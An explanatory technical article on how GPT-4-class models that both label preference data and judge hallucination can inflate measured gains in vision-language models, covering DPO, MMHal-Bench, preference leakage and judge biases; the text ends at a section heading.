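# Circular evaluation when GPT-4-class models both label the training data and score hallucination in vision-language models

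## How hallucination is trained down and scored, and where the circle arises

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. Most open models join a vision encoder, which turns the image into numerical vectors, to a large language model, which processes those vectors alongside the prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answers are fluent but often partly false. A model may give an object the wrong colour or mention an object that isn't in the picture. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

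Since 2023 several research groups have tried to reduce hallucination by training vision-language models on feedback about their answers. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so many groups use a GPT-4-class model instead, meaning a general proprietary model of GPT-4's generation or later. A GPT model often grades the trained model's open-ended answers too, because grading them by hand is laborious. A better grade may then mean that the trained model describes images more accurately, but it may also mean that the model has learned to write in a style that GPT models rate highly, or to make the same mistakes they do.

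### What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a blue kettle on a stove, two mugs beside it and an empty windowsill. A model describes it as "A red kettle stands on the stove next to two mugs, while a cat sleeps on the windowsill." The stove and the mugs are right, the colour is wrong and the cat is invented. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, describe this mixture as typical, since a response can identify the main scene correctly and still invent an object, an attribute or a relationship. Omission is a different kind of fault, so "There is a kettle on the stove" contains no hallucination even though it leaves out the mugs.

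Vision-language models hallucinate partly because of how developers build them. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024) explains that the language model learns from text alone before it is connected to images, so it tends to rely on what usually goes together in text when it should be using the picture.

The usual summary figure is the hallucination rate, the share of responses that a named evaluator judges to state something the image does not support. The kettle answer counts once even though it contains two errors, so a model that drops the cat but keeps the red kettle does not improve its rate. The evaluator has to be named because some cases are open to argument. For example, if the model adds that someone is about to make tea, that could be judged a false claim or a fair inference.

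### From candidate answers to a trained student

Training starts with a base model and a set of images with prompts. Researchers sample candidate responses to each prompt, either from the base model or from a pool of other models. A labeller, which may be a person or a model, then turns the candidates into feedback. Amirloo and colleagues distinguish between ranking existing responses and constructing a pair. To construct a pair, the labeller either corrects a flawed response to make the preferred one or adds errors to a good response to make the rejected one. Two ranked responses may differ in length, tone and layout as well as accuracy, whereas a constructed pair can differ in little besides the error, so the model has fewer unrelated differences to learn from.

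Researchers feed the result into one of two common training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses token by token, so it teaches the phrasing along with the facts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text models, trains on pairs. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

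Here $x$ is the image with its prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The shift $s(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of a response $y$ since training began, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. Before training, the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, with $\beta$ at the common value of 0.1, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts, so the model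 can reduce it largely by making the rejected response less likely.

The formula reflects what the image actually shows only through the labeller's choice of which response to call $y_w$. If the preferred responses are more accurate and also longer, DPO will push the model towards both accuracy and length. DPO also cannot discount a bad label. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient puts more weight on pairs that the model, measured against its starting point, currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. A mislabelled pair that conflicts with the rest of the data therefore keeps a heavy weight.

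The trained model is the student. Researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of images and questions, and a judge scores any open-ended answers. The gain is the change in score or hallucination rate from the base model to the student.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used GPT models both to label the training data and to score hallucination in the trained model. The team collected about 82,000 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of twelve respond to each. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rated every response for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. The team then paired the responses, marked the one with the higher average rating as preferred, and discarded ties. Training the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO produced Silkie and raised the score on MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4 judges, from 2.89 to 3.02.

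Two details of that design affect how to interpret the gain. The labels average three ratings, so a response rated 5, 3 and 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, although it is less faithful. GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool, and it gave its own responses the highest average, 4.70 against 3.95 for the runner-up. The student must therefore often have learned to prefer GPT-4V's own writing. GPT-4V may well have deserved the top place, but the student had no way to learn its accuracy without also learning its style.

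### MMHal-Bench

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench to measure hallucination in realistic, open-ended answers, whereas earlier benchmarks had relied on yes/no questions. It has 96 image questions in eight categories: object attributes, adversarial objects (questions about something not in the picture), comparison, counting, spatial relations, environment, holistic description, and a catch-all category that includes reading text. To make the set hard, the team kept questions on which an early version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, hallucinated.

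GPT-4 could not accept images through its public interface at the time, and the original judge works from text alone. It receives the names of the object categories in the image, the question, a human-written reference answer, and the response to be scored. The prompt defines a hallucination as information "not present or implied in the image or previous conversation" and includes five worked examples. The judge must give a short explanation followed by a rating.

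| Rating | Informativeness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | very informative, with good analysis or reasoning | no |
| 5 | very informative | no |
| 4 | somewhat informative | no |
| 3 | not informative | no |
| 2 | very informative | yes |
| 1 | somewhat informative | yes |
| 0 | not informative | yes |

A response that scores below 3 counts as hallucinated, as Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Papers usually report both the mean rating and the hallucination rate.

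The mean rating and the hallucination rate can diverge because the rating also rewards informativeness. Sun and colleagues found that preference training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's mean rating from 1.76 to 2.05, while its hallucination rate went from 0.67 to 0.68. The rubric also places an uninformative answer with no hallucination (3) above an informative answer with one (2), and the same team warns that short or evasive responses can score well.

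The small sample adds to the difficulty. With 96 answers, changing one shifts the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Silkie's gain of 0.13 in average rating is roughly 12 rating points in total, so three answers moving from 1 to 5 would account for nearly all of it.

Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on two models' responses with human verdicts and found 94% agreement on whether a hallucination was present. That is a good result for a judge that never sees the image, although Amirloo and colleagues later found that it marked correct details as hallucinations when the reference omitted them. But neither of the two models had been trained on preferences labelled by a GPT model, and the agreement may not hold for a model whose training moved it towards responses the judge tends to rate well.

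Researchers still use the benchmark regularly, but the judge model varies. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4, while *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5. Using the same questions does not put the two sets of scores on the same scale.

### Where the circle closes

A judge is related to the labeller if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if both belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture, training data or lineage. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these three relations for text models, and they apply unchanged to vision-language models. For example, GPT-4V as labeller and GPT-4 as judge are related.

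Using GPT to label training data does not by itself make an evaluation circular. Alqahtani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model review preference pairs, kept a pair if either model approved it, and cautioned that approval is "not independently established ground truth". But they scored their student models on benchmarks such as AMBER, which uses no language model as judge, so no related model could reward any preferences the students had picked up from the approving models.

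When the judge is related to the model that labeled the training data, a better score has at least three possible explanations. Suppose the judge finds hallucinations in 58 of the base model's 96 answers and in 48 of the student's. The student may have become more accurate, for example by now correctly describing a kettle as "blue".

The student may instead have adopted the judge's style. It still cannot tell the colour, but it writes "what appears to be a red kettle" in the kind of well-ordered paragraph the labeller preferred, and the judge accepts the claim. Li and colleagues, in defining preference leakage, name style, format and wording as features that a student can inherit from the model that generated its training data and that a related judge tends to favour.

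The student may instead have adopted the judge's errors. Suppose the labeller misidentifies a folded towel on a windowsill as a cat. It ranks responses that mention the cat higher, the student learns to mention cats in such scenes, and a judge from the same model family also misidentifies the towel as a cat. The original MMHal-Bench judge cannot make that mistake because it is not given the image. It can still make the same inferences as the labeller about what a scene implies, such as that a kettle and two mugs mean someone is about to make tea.

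In all three cases, the judge labels 48 of the 96 answers as hallucinated. Real student models probably combine the three cases, and the score does not show how much each contributes.

### Why a shared family proves nothing alone

A good reply to the concern about circularity is that if the labeller and judge are both accurate, training should produce agreement with them. Similarly, an exam isn't circular just because a pupil who learned arithmetic from one competent teacher gives the answers that another expects.

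Some evidence supports the premise. In the VLFeedback study, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 sampled comparisons, the same rate at which the humans agreed with one another. But those comparisons concerned overall quality, and two evaluators can agree with people equally often while making mistakes on different items.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a related question, whether judges are right when they prefer their own responses, on text tasks with checkable answers. Strong models were mostly right. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, in cases where exactly one of the two responses was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own response. But when its own response was wrong, it still chose that response 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because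 a strong model is seldom wrong.

Even the second figure may reflect less favouritism than it seems. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong response with another model's wrong response to the same question, and found that judges often voted for that one too. The judges were unsure about hard questions, whichever model had written the answer. About half of the earlier self-preference results that the study re-examined lost statistical significance under this control.

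Using models from the same family to label the training data and judge hallucination is a reason to check the judge's scores. The scores are reliable only to the extent that the judge is accurate on the answers that training changed, and its average accuracy does not establish that.

### Inflation

What a check should estimate is inflation: the part of a gain that a related judge reports and an equally capable unrelated judge would not. In symbols,

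$$\text{inflation} = G_{\text{related}} - G_{\text{unrelated}}$$

where each $G$ is the gain from base model to student according to that judge. The definition adapts the one Li and colleagues give for preference leakage, which compares the student's scores under a related judge and an unrelated judge of comparable ability. Working with gains removes a nuisance, since some judges are simply stricter than others.

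In a hypothetical example, a related judge measures a hallucination rate of 60% for the base model and 45% for the student, a gain of 15 points. An unrelated judge, which is stricter on both models, finds 66% and 55%, a gain of 11 points. The inflation is therefore 4 points, a little over a quarter of the reported gain. Comparing only the student's two rates, 45% and 55%, would suggest an inflation of 10 points, but 6 of those come from the unrelated judge's strictness, which also raises the base model's rate from 60% to 66%.

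Equal capability matters because a weaker judge that overlooks small errors in the base model's answers will also overlook their removal, and the improvement it misses will look like inflation. The comparison can also miss real inflation. If both judges reward confident, detailed prose, the effect is present in both gains and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The 11 points that remain in the example are the unrelated judge's estimate of the improvement, and they may also be partly false.

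## Tracing which models labelled the data and which scored the answers

Circular evaluation can inflate scores only if the judge is related to the labeller, so the first step is to identify which model labelled the data and which scored the answers. Papers often reduce the labelling to a single table entry, such as "GPT-4V" or "Self". A fuller record lists every point where a GPT model was used on the training data or the benchmark, and what it contributed.

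### Where a GPT model can enter

The GPT model influences the student most directly when it writes the preferred response. The student then trains on the labeller's own sentences and can pick up their length and how often they hedge. Correcting the student's response usually introduces less of the labeller's text. If the student wrote "A red kettle stands on the stove" and the labeller changes "red" to "blue", the pair contains one word from the labeller, although a labeller with loose instructions may rewrite the whole sentence. When the labeller inserts errors into a good response, its text becomes part of the rejected response, and DPO makes that text less likely. The student may then learn to avoid any phrasing introduced with the errors, which could lower its score with a related judge.

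Ranking and approval add a labeller's verdicts to the training data but no new text. When a labeller ranks two responses, both may come from other models, and when it approves pairs, it only decides which ones stay in the training set. These verdicts can still teach the student model to prefer a style. Suppose a labeller picks the longer response in 60 of every 100 pairs whose responses are equally accurate. The student is then trained towards the longer response in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40, even if the labeller wrote none of the responses.

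In a benchmark, a GPT model may write the reference answers, extract the objects a response mentions, or act as judge. The student model isn't trained on this output, but its score can still benefit from what it learned in training. For instance, a GPT-written reference favours responses that mention the details GPT models tend to mention. MMHal-Bench avoids that problem because people wrote its references.

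The training method also affects how much of the labeller's text reaches the student. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) took 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised and measured the probability the student assigned to the revised versions. DPO alone hardly changed these probabilities, but running SFT on revised responses first clearly raised them. KL divergence, which measures how far the 7-billion-parameter student's next-token predictions had moved from the base model's, averaged 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after SFT and DPO.

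The DPO loss helps to explain the difference, because it rewards a change in probability rather than the probability itself. If a phrase goes from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability rises by 4.6, which is a large change for the loss, but the student will still almost never write it. SFT keeps raising the phrase's probability until it is likely. The revised responses contain corrected facts as well as GPT-4V's wording, so the measurement does not show how much of the style the student learned. It does suggest that text from a GPT model matters more in a pipeline with an SFT step.

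### How each pipeline made its labels

GPT-4V rated the responses in VLFeedback and was also one of the 12 models that wrote them. If the team drew evenly from the pool, GPT-4V should have written one of the two responses in about a sixth (2 in 12) of the roughly 399,000 pairs, usually the preferred one because of its high ratings. In the other pairs it only rated the responses. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Silkie*, the first paper on the dataset, that GPT-4V's high ratings may partly reflect its role as annotator and its "proclivity for detailed responses". GPT models also wrote many of the instructions. LLaVA and SVIT, two collections that GPT-4 synthesised, supplied 42,437 of the 80,258 instructions (53%) in that version of the dataset.

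POVID, the method in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), appears to use a GPT model only to insert errors. The team took 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of image questions with answers, and treated the existing answers as preferred. GPT-4V then inserted errors into them to make the rejected versions. In captions, it added objects that often occur together, changed relations between objects or altered attributes such as colour. For example, it added fishing poles to a caption about two men in a boat. In reasoning tasks, it corrupted the reasoning and, where necessary, the final answer. A second training stage needed no GPT model. The team added noise to the image and used the student model's own mistaken predictions as rejected text.

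GPT models wrote both answers in POVID's first-stage pairs, including the preferred answers that Zhou and colleagues call ground truth. The preferred answers come from the LLaVA dataset. Li and colleagues explain in the VLFeedback paper that its creators gave ChatGPT or GPT-4 text descriptions of images and had it write the dataset's descriptions, reasoning and conversations. The effect on style is probably small, because the base model, LLaVA-1.5, belongs to a series already trained on this data.

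Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4V a larger role in their own method, OPA-DPO. The student first responds to 4,800 prompts. GPT-4V receives each response with the image, the prompt and a reference answer. It scores every sentence for the severity of any hallucination, classifies wrong sentences as errors of image recognition or of language comprehension, and revises them as little as possible. The team runs SFT on the revised and reference answers, then DPO with both preferred over the student's original response. GPT-4V's scores and classifications also determine each sentence's weight in parts of the DPO loss. The reference answers are the preferred responses from another dataset, RLAIF-V, so a second labeller's choices also affect the training data.

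RLAIF-V takes both responses in a pair from the student and uses the open model LLaVA-NeXT, or in one version the student itself, to label which has fewer errors.

HALVA also starts from a correct answer and, according to Google Research, alters its objects and attributes to produce a hallucinated version. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), one term of the loss penalises the hallucinated phrases relative to the correct ones, and a second keeps the student close to its original behaviour on every token. The student can therefore pick up little of the labeller's general style.

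It is less certain which model altered HALVA's answers. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4V. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also lists GPT-4V in its results table, but its text cites HALVA among methods that depend on models "such as GPT-4V or Gemini Vision Pro". A comparison table in another group's paper is not enough to settle which model was used. HALVA is a Google project, so Google's own Gemini is a plausible choice. If Gemini altered the answers, HALVA's labeller has no known relation to a GPT-4 judge.

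*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) used GPT-4 to check and correct a student model's answers to questions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated images. GPT-4 compared each response with the dataset's answer, marked it true or false, and corrected the false ones. The training method, TL-DPO, applies the text part of its loss only to the words that changed. If GPT-4 corrects the time on a clock from "11:20" to "15:26", the student learns from the time and not from the rest of the sentence. The main text names GPT-4 as the labeller, but an appendix attributes both steps to ChatGPT, so the exact model is unclear.

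Two older pipelines used human labels. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the hallucinated segments of a model's responses. Sun and colleagues, who introduced LLaVA-RLHF along with MMHal-Bench, had people compare pairs of responses and trained a reward model on their choices. Yang and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF's feedback as "Self-Reward", perhaps because of that reward model, although it was trained on human preferences.

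Alqahtani and colleagues used GPT models mainly to approve preference pairs. They started with 8,386 released pairs produced by an earlier method, HSA-DPO. When GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both rejected a pair, LLaVA-1.5 was given their reasons and tried to repair the preferred response, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the repair. In the simpler of two set-ups, 7,818 pairs passed at once and 244 more passed after repair, so 97% of the final 8,062 pairs were unchanged from the HSA-DPO release. Adding two worked examples to the reviewing prompt raised the number of initial rejections from 568 to 1,254. The reviewing models were the same in both set-ups, so a record of approvals should include the prompt as well as the model's name.

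### Who scored the answers

Most of these students have a score on MMHal-Bench, whose standard judge is GPT-4, but the papers differ in how precisely they identify the judge. Lim and colleagues give a dated version, gpt-4-0613, while Yang and colleagues say only GPT-4. For Silkie, Li and colleagues used the benchmark's original scripts, which implies GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues say GPT-4V, although the original judge works from text alone. Yoon and colleagues don't name a judge.

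The missing detail matters because even the base model's score varies between papers. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a mean rating of 2.42 in Zhou and colleagues' paper, 2.22 in Lim and colleagues' and 2.01 in Yang and colleagues'. Differences in the judge's version or in how each team sampled the model's responses could account for some of that spread. The spread of 0.41 is larger than the 0.27 gain that Zhou and colleagues report for POVID.

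A gain is therefore meaningful only if the same judge scored the base model and the student under the same settings. Comparison tables often combine scores from several papers, which breaks this rule. When Yang and colleagues retested POVID, it scored 2.08 and its base model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 2.01. Yoon and colleagues list that 2.08 beside a score of 2.42 for LLaVA-1.5, so POVID appears to have made the model worse. Results also differ among papers in which one team tested both models. POVID gained 0.27 over its base model in Zhou and colleagues' paper and 0.07 in Yang and colleagues', but lost 0.04 in Lim and colleagues'.

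### Three grades of relatedness

The three relations that *Preference Leakage* defines matter separately because the size of the leakage differs between them.

In the closest grade of overlap, the same model labels the data and scores the answers. A shared product name is weak evidence of this because a developer can change the model behind the name, so a firm entry needs dated versions. POVID belongs in this grade if its judge was GPT-4V, as Zhou and colleagues report, but in the family grade if they used the standard text-only judge.

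RLAIF-V probably falls under inheritance, where one model descends from the other. Li, Xie and colleagues say the LLaVA models in their pool were trained on data that text-only GPT-4 synthesised, and LLaVA-NeXT is a later model in that series. LLaVA-NeXT's labels may therefore reflect GPT-4's preferences indirectly, even though no GPT model labelled the pairs.

Silkie and OPA-DPO belong in the family grade because neither GPT-4V nor GPT-4 is known to be derived from the other. OpenAI has not published enough about how it built the two models to rule out a closer relation.

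In the table below, brackets around GPT-4 mean that it is the benchmark's standard judge and that the entry still needs confirming.

| Pipeline | Source of preferred response | Source of rejected response | Who ranked, scored or approved | Judge on MMHal-Bench | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback (Silkie) | 12 models, including GPT-4V | the same 12 models | GPT-4V | GPT-4 | same family |
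| POVID | LLaVA-Instruct answers by GPT models | GPT-4V's inserted errors; the student on noisy images | nobody | GPT-4V as reported | same model or same family |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V's revisions; RLAIF-V's preferred responses | the student | GPT-4V | GPT-4 | same family |
| HALVA | existing correct answers | GPT-4V or Gemini, altering those answers | nobody | (GPT-4) | same family or unrelated |
| RLHF-V | people, correcting a model's response | the uncorrected response | people | (GPT-4) | none through the labels |
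| LLaVA-RLHF | the model in training | the model in training | people | GPT-4 | none through the labels |
| RLAIF-V | the student | the student | LLaVA-NeXT or the student | GPT-4 in Yang and colleagues' retest | probably inheritance |
| TL-DPO | GPT-4, correcting the student | the student | GPT-4 | (GPT-4) | same model or same family |
| HSA-DPO pairs with approval | HSA-DPO's rewrites, some repaired by LLaVA-1.5 | HSA-DPO's original responses | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini, GPT-4.1-mini | not used | no related judge |

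The grade alone does not predict how much inflation to expect. POVID may use the same model to label and to score, but it trains the student to avoid GPT-4V's text. Silkie's labeller and judge are only from the same family, but Silkie was trained on tens of thousands of pairs in which GPT-4V had probably rated its own text higher. Silkie therefore seems more likely than POVID to have picked up a style that a GPT judge scores highly.

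### Relations that are easy to miss

Outsiders cannot trace some relations between models. Developers of proprietary models seldom publish their full training data, and text from GPT models is now common on the web, so another company's model may have been trained on it. Calling two models "unrelated" can therefore only mean that no relation between them is known.

Open models are easier to trace, but tracing them can mean reading several papers. Alqahtani and colleagues used models to approve pairs that came from HSA-DPO, so a record of only the approving models would miss where the pairs originated. HSA-DPO built them with a hallucination detector trained on detailed AI feedback, and Yang and colleagues list GPT-4 and GPT-4V as the source of that feedback. Nearly all the pairs passed unchanged, so the older GPT models probably shaped the data more than the approving models did.

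The base model can also have been trained on GPT-generated data. This is true of LLaVA-1.5, the starting point for most of the student models in the table, including some that learned from human labels. A GPT judge may therefore favour its writing even before preference training. Much of this advantage should cancel when the gain is calculated, because it also raises the base model's score, but it would not cancel if preference training strengthened the traits learned from GPT data.

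Short labels can also leave out models that shaped the data. Lim and colleagues list the feedback for their method, AVES-DPO, as "Self" because the student writes its own corrections. But two object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models determine which statements need correcting. Mistakes in their verdicts can reach the student, although their style does not. No GPT model is used at that stage. The team later had GPT-4o compare 500 of the finished pairs, and it chose the corrected response 87% of the time. The data was already complete, so this comparison could not have influenced the student.

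Benchmarks that appear to follow fixed rules need the same scrutiny. Object HalBench counts the objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. Human annotations establish which objects are in the image, but a program or model still has to extract the object names from the caption. Lim and colleagues did this by exact word matching on 500 images, without a language model. Yang and colleagues ran 300 instances through the code that the RLHF-V team released. The benchmark's name does not identify the extractor, so checking for a GPT model requires looking at the code and its settings. Alqahtani and colleagues, who also used Object HalBench, advise verifying evaluator versions and answer parsing before comparing scores with published ones.

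A GPT extractor leaves less room for favouritism than a GPT judge, but it still leaves some. Suppose a caption mentions "what appears to be a cat" on a windowsill that holds only a folded towel. Exact matching finds the word "cat" and counts a hallucination. A GPT extractor might not count the hedged phrase as a mention, and a student model that had learned to hedge would then get a better score. If the caption plainly stated that there was a cat, mistaking the towel for a cat could not improve the score, because the annotations determine which objects are present.

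## Checking what the judge can see and what it rewards

Some of a judge's mistakes have nothing to do with its model family. It may lack the information to check a claim, or it may reward detail more than accuracy. If such mistakes affect the student's scores more than the base model's, they change the measured gain. A GPT judge and an unrelated judge may then report different gains because of ordinary error that looks like favouritism, so evaluators need to measure that error before attributing the difference to the judge's family.

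### What a text-only judge misses

The original MMHal-Bench judge must infer the picture's contents from a list of object categories and one reference answer. If the reference for the kitchen photograph mentions a blue kettle and two mugs, and a response adds that the kettle has a wooden handle, the judge cannot check whether that is true. Treating unlisted details as hallucinations penalises accurate description, but accepting them lets invented details through.

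RLHF-V concludes that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from these incomplete annotations. It keeps GPT-4's scores for informativeness but relies on people to decide whether each response contains a hallucination.

Amirloo and colleagues at Apple checked the judge's scores by hand while comparing two models and disagreed with 21 of 96, or about 22%. The judge accepted some hallucinations, rejected some valid answers, and often underrated how helpful a response was. The team therefore built MMHalBench-Vision, which gives GPT-4o the image along with the original text annotations and keeps the same prompt and rating scale. They found that its scores reflected real hallucinations better.

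Researchers still use text-only judges. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label hallucinations in answers to 10,000 questions, giving it only the question, the reference answer and the response. About two-thirds of the questions were yes/no, and a reference answer is usually enough to check those. It is much less useful for checking a long description.

### The same students under both judges

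Amirloo et al. and Lim et al. each scored several students with both versions of the benchmark. The table shows each student's mean rating minus that of the untrained model in the same comparison. SENTINEL is another preference-training method, and Lim et al. list the student itself as the source of its feedback.

| Student | Source of feedback | Tested by | Text-only judge | Judge with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
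| LLaVA-1.6-7B trained on VLFeedback | GPT-4V | Amirloo and colleagues | +0.01 | +0.24 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B trained on POVID's data | GPT-4V | Amirloo and colleagues | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B trained on RLHF-V's data | people | Amirloo and colleagues | +0.20 | +0.51 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | people | Lim and colleagues | −0.16 | −0.67 |
| POVID | GPT-4V | Lim and colleagues | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| SENTINEL | the student | Lim and colleagues | −0.18 | +0.16 |
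| AVES-DPO | the student, guided by other open models | Lim and colleagues | +0.13 | +0.10 |

LLaVA-RLHF's mean rating changes the most when the judge changes, falling from 2.06 to 1.55. The untrained model in that comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B, has a mean rating of 2.22 under both judges. LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate also rises from 0.64 to 0.78, which is about 13 more of the 96 answers. On the benchmark's scale, an answer usually loses three points when its verdict changes to "hallucinated" and its informativeness stays the same, so 13 changed verdicts account for about 39 of the 49 points lost in total.

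LLaVA-RLHF's score dropped by half a point under a new judge. This cannot simply be because the earlier GPT judge favoured a model trained on GPT-4V's labels, since LLaVA-RLHF learned from human preferences. The cause may be its long answers. The RLHF-V team observed that LLaVA-RLHF tends to add long passages that can be unreasonable or irrelevant, and a text-only judge has little means of checking them.

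LLaVA-1.5 is only a reference point for LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues trained from their own fine-tuned model. They scored that model at 1.76, so the negative figures in the table do not mean that preference training made it worse. LLaVA-1.5's steady 2.22 does not prove that the judges agreed about its answers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

Two students that Amirloo and colleagues trained show how a change of judge can be mistaken for a family effect. The VLFeedback student gains almost nothing according to text-only GPT-4 and 0.24 according to GPT-4o. The gain of the student trained on RLHF-V's human corrections rises even more, from 0.20 to 0.51, so the VLFeedback student's increase need not mean that GPT-4o rewards preferences learned from GPT-4V. Much of the increase in both cases comes from the base model, whose rating drops by 0.20 when the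 judge sees the image. A student trained on human labels is a useful control because GPT labels cannot explain any change in its gain.

Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, POVID's change of 0.12 amounts to about 12 rating points, which four changed verdicts would produce.

Showing the judge the image does not always bring its scores closer to human ones. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF, Lim and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 66% from the text-only judge and 86% from the judge with the image. The RLHF-V team's human evaluators found hallucinations in 65.6% of that model's answers to the same questions, almost exactly the text-only figure. The two teams may have sampled different answers, and the text-only judge and the humans could have disagreed on individual answers despite the similar totals. Still,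 the judge with the image may have been too harsh on this model.

MMHalBench-Vision also replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4o, so its scores combine the effects of showing the judge the image and changing the judge model. Running GPT-4o on the same answers with and without the image would separate the two effects.

### Replacing the image with a full description

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept a text-only judge but gave it far more text. Its benchmark, RefoMB, has 120 images with three instructions each. GPT-4V described each image in response to six prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results into a draft. Human annotators then corrected and extended the draft over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students checked it. The descriptions average 706 words. GPT-4 reads the description, compares the tested model's response with GPT-4V's response to the same instruction, and decides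 which has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful.

The team considered having GPT-4V judge with direct access to the image, but decided against it because GPT-4V was often wrong about which objects were present and how many there were.

To test RefoMB, a human annotator checked the judge's decisions on a sample of 100 comparisons per benchmark between responses from six models. The annotator agreed with 96 decisions on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But seeing the judge's decision before assessing it may have raised agreement on both benchmarks. The six models included two base models and the students trained from them. The paper reports only overall agreement, so we can't tell whether the judge was as accurate on the students as on the base models.

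RefoMB's descriptions could also favour students that learned from GPT-4V. People corrected GPT-4V's drafts, but its choice of what to mention probably still influenced the final text. A description would confirm more of a student's claims if the student had learned to mention the same things, but it might not confirm other true details.

### Judges that see the image but reward detail

Even a judge that receives the image may make little use of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 7,756 pairs of answers with human preferences from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. GPT-4o chose the answer people preferred 65.46% of the time without the image and 66.45% with it. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, the image raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.92% to 61.12%.

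The researchers suspected that the judges were choosing whichever answer was more informative. To identify that answer in each pair, they had GPT-4o compare the two for helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, without showing it the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. GPT-4o as judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Zou and colleagues call this difference of 59 percentage points informativeness bias.

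GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when the preferred answer was the more informative one and 26.3% when it was not. The overall accuracy of 66% hides this gap because the first kind of pair made up 68% of the total. If the two kinds were equally common, overall accuracy would be about 56%.

Length explains part of the effect. The team had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, then kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

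The figures measure visual error imperfectly. People may prefer a less informative answer because it is clearer or more direct, so the judge's failures on those pairs are not all overlooked hallucinations. GPT-4o also sorted the pairs it later judged, which could exaggerate its own bias. However, human annotators agreed with 91% of a sample of its sorting decisions, and judges from other developers showed the same bias. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 79.9% and 39.3% on the two groups, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B scored 82.2% and 29.3%.

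A student that has learned to write detailed answers could benefit from this bias even when some of the details are false and the judge is unrelated to the labeller. Switching the judge to Gemini may not reveal the problem, because Gemini rewards detail too. The size of the effect on MMHal-Bench is unknown, since its judge rates answers one at a time and Zou and colleagues tested pairs of answers.

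Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected answers into one reference, and compare the originals with it before choosing. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, a large improvement but still below chance. When the team instead had the judge write its own reference before seeing the candidates, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 65.1%, slightly below the original 66.5%, because it began to reject true details that its reference had left out, as the text-only MMHal-Bench judge does.

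### Preferences and shared blind spots

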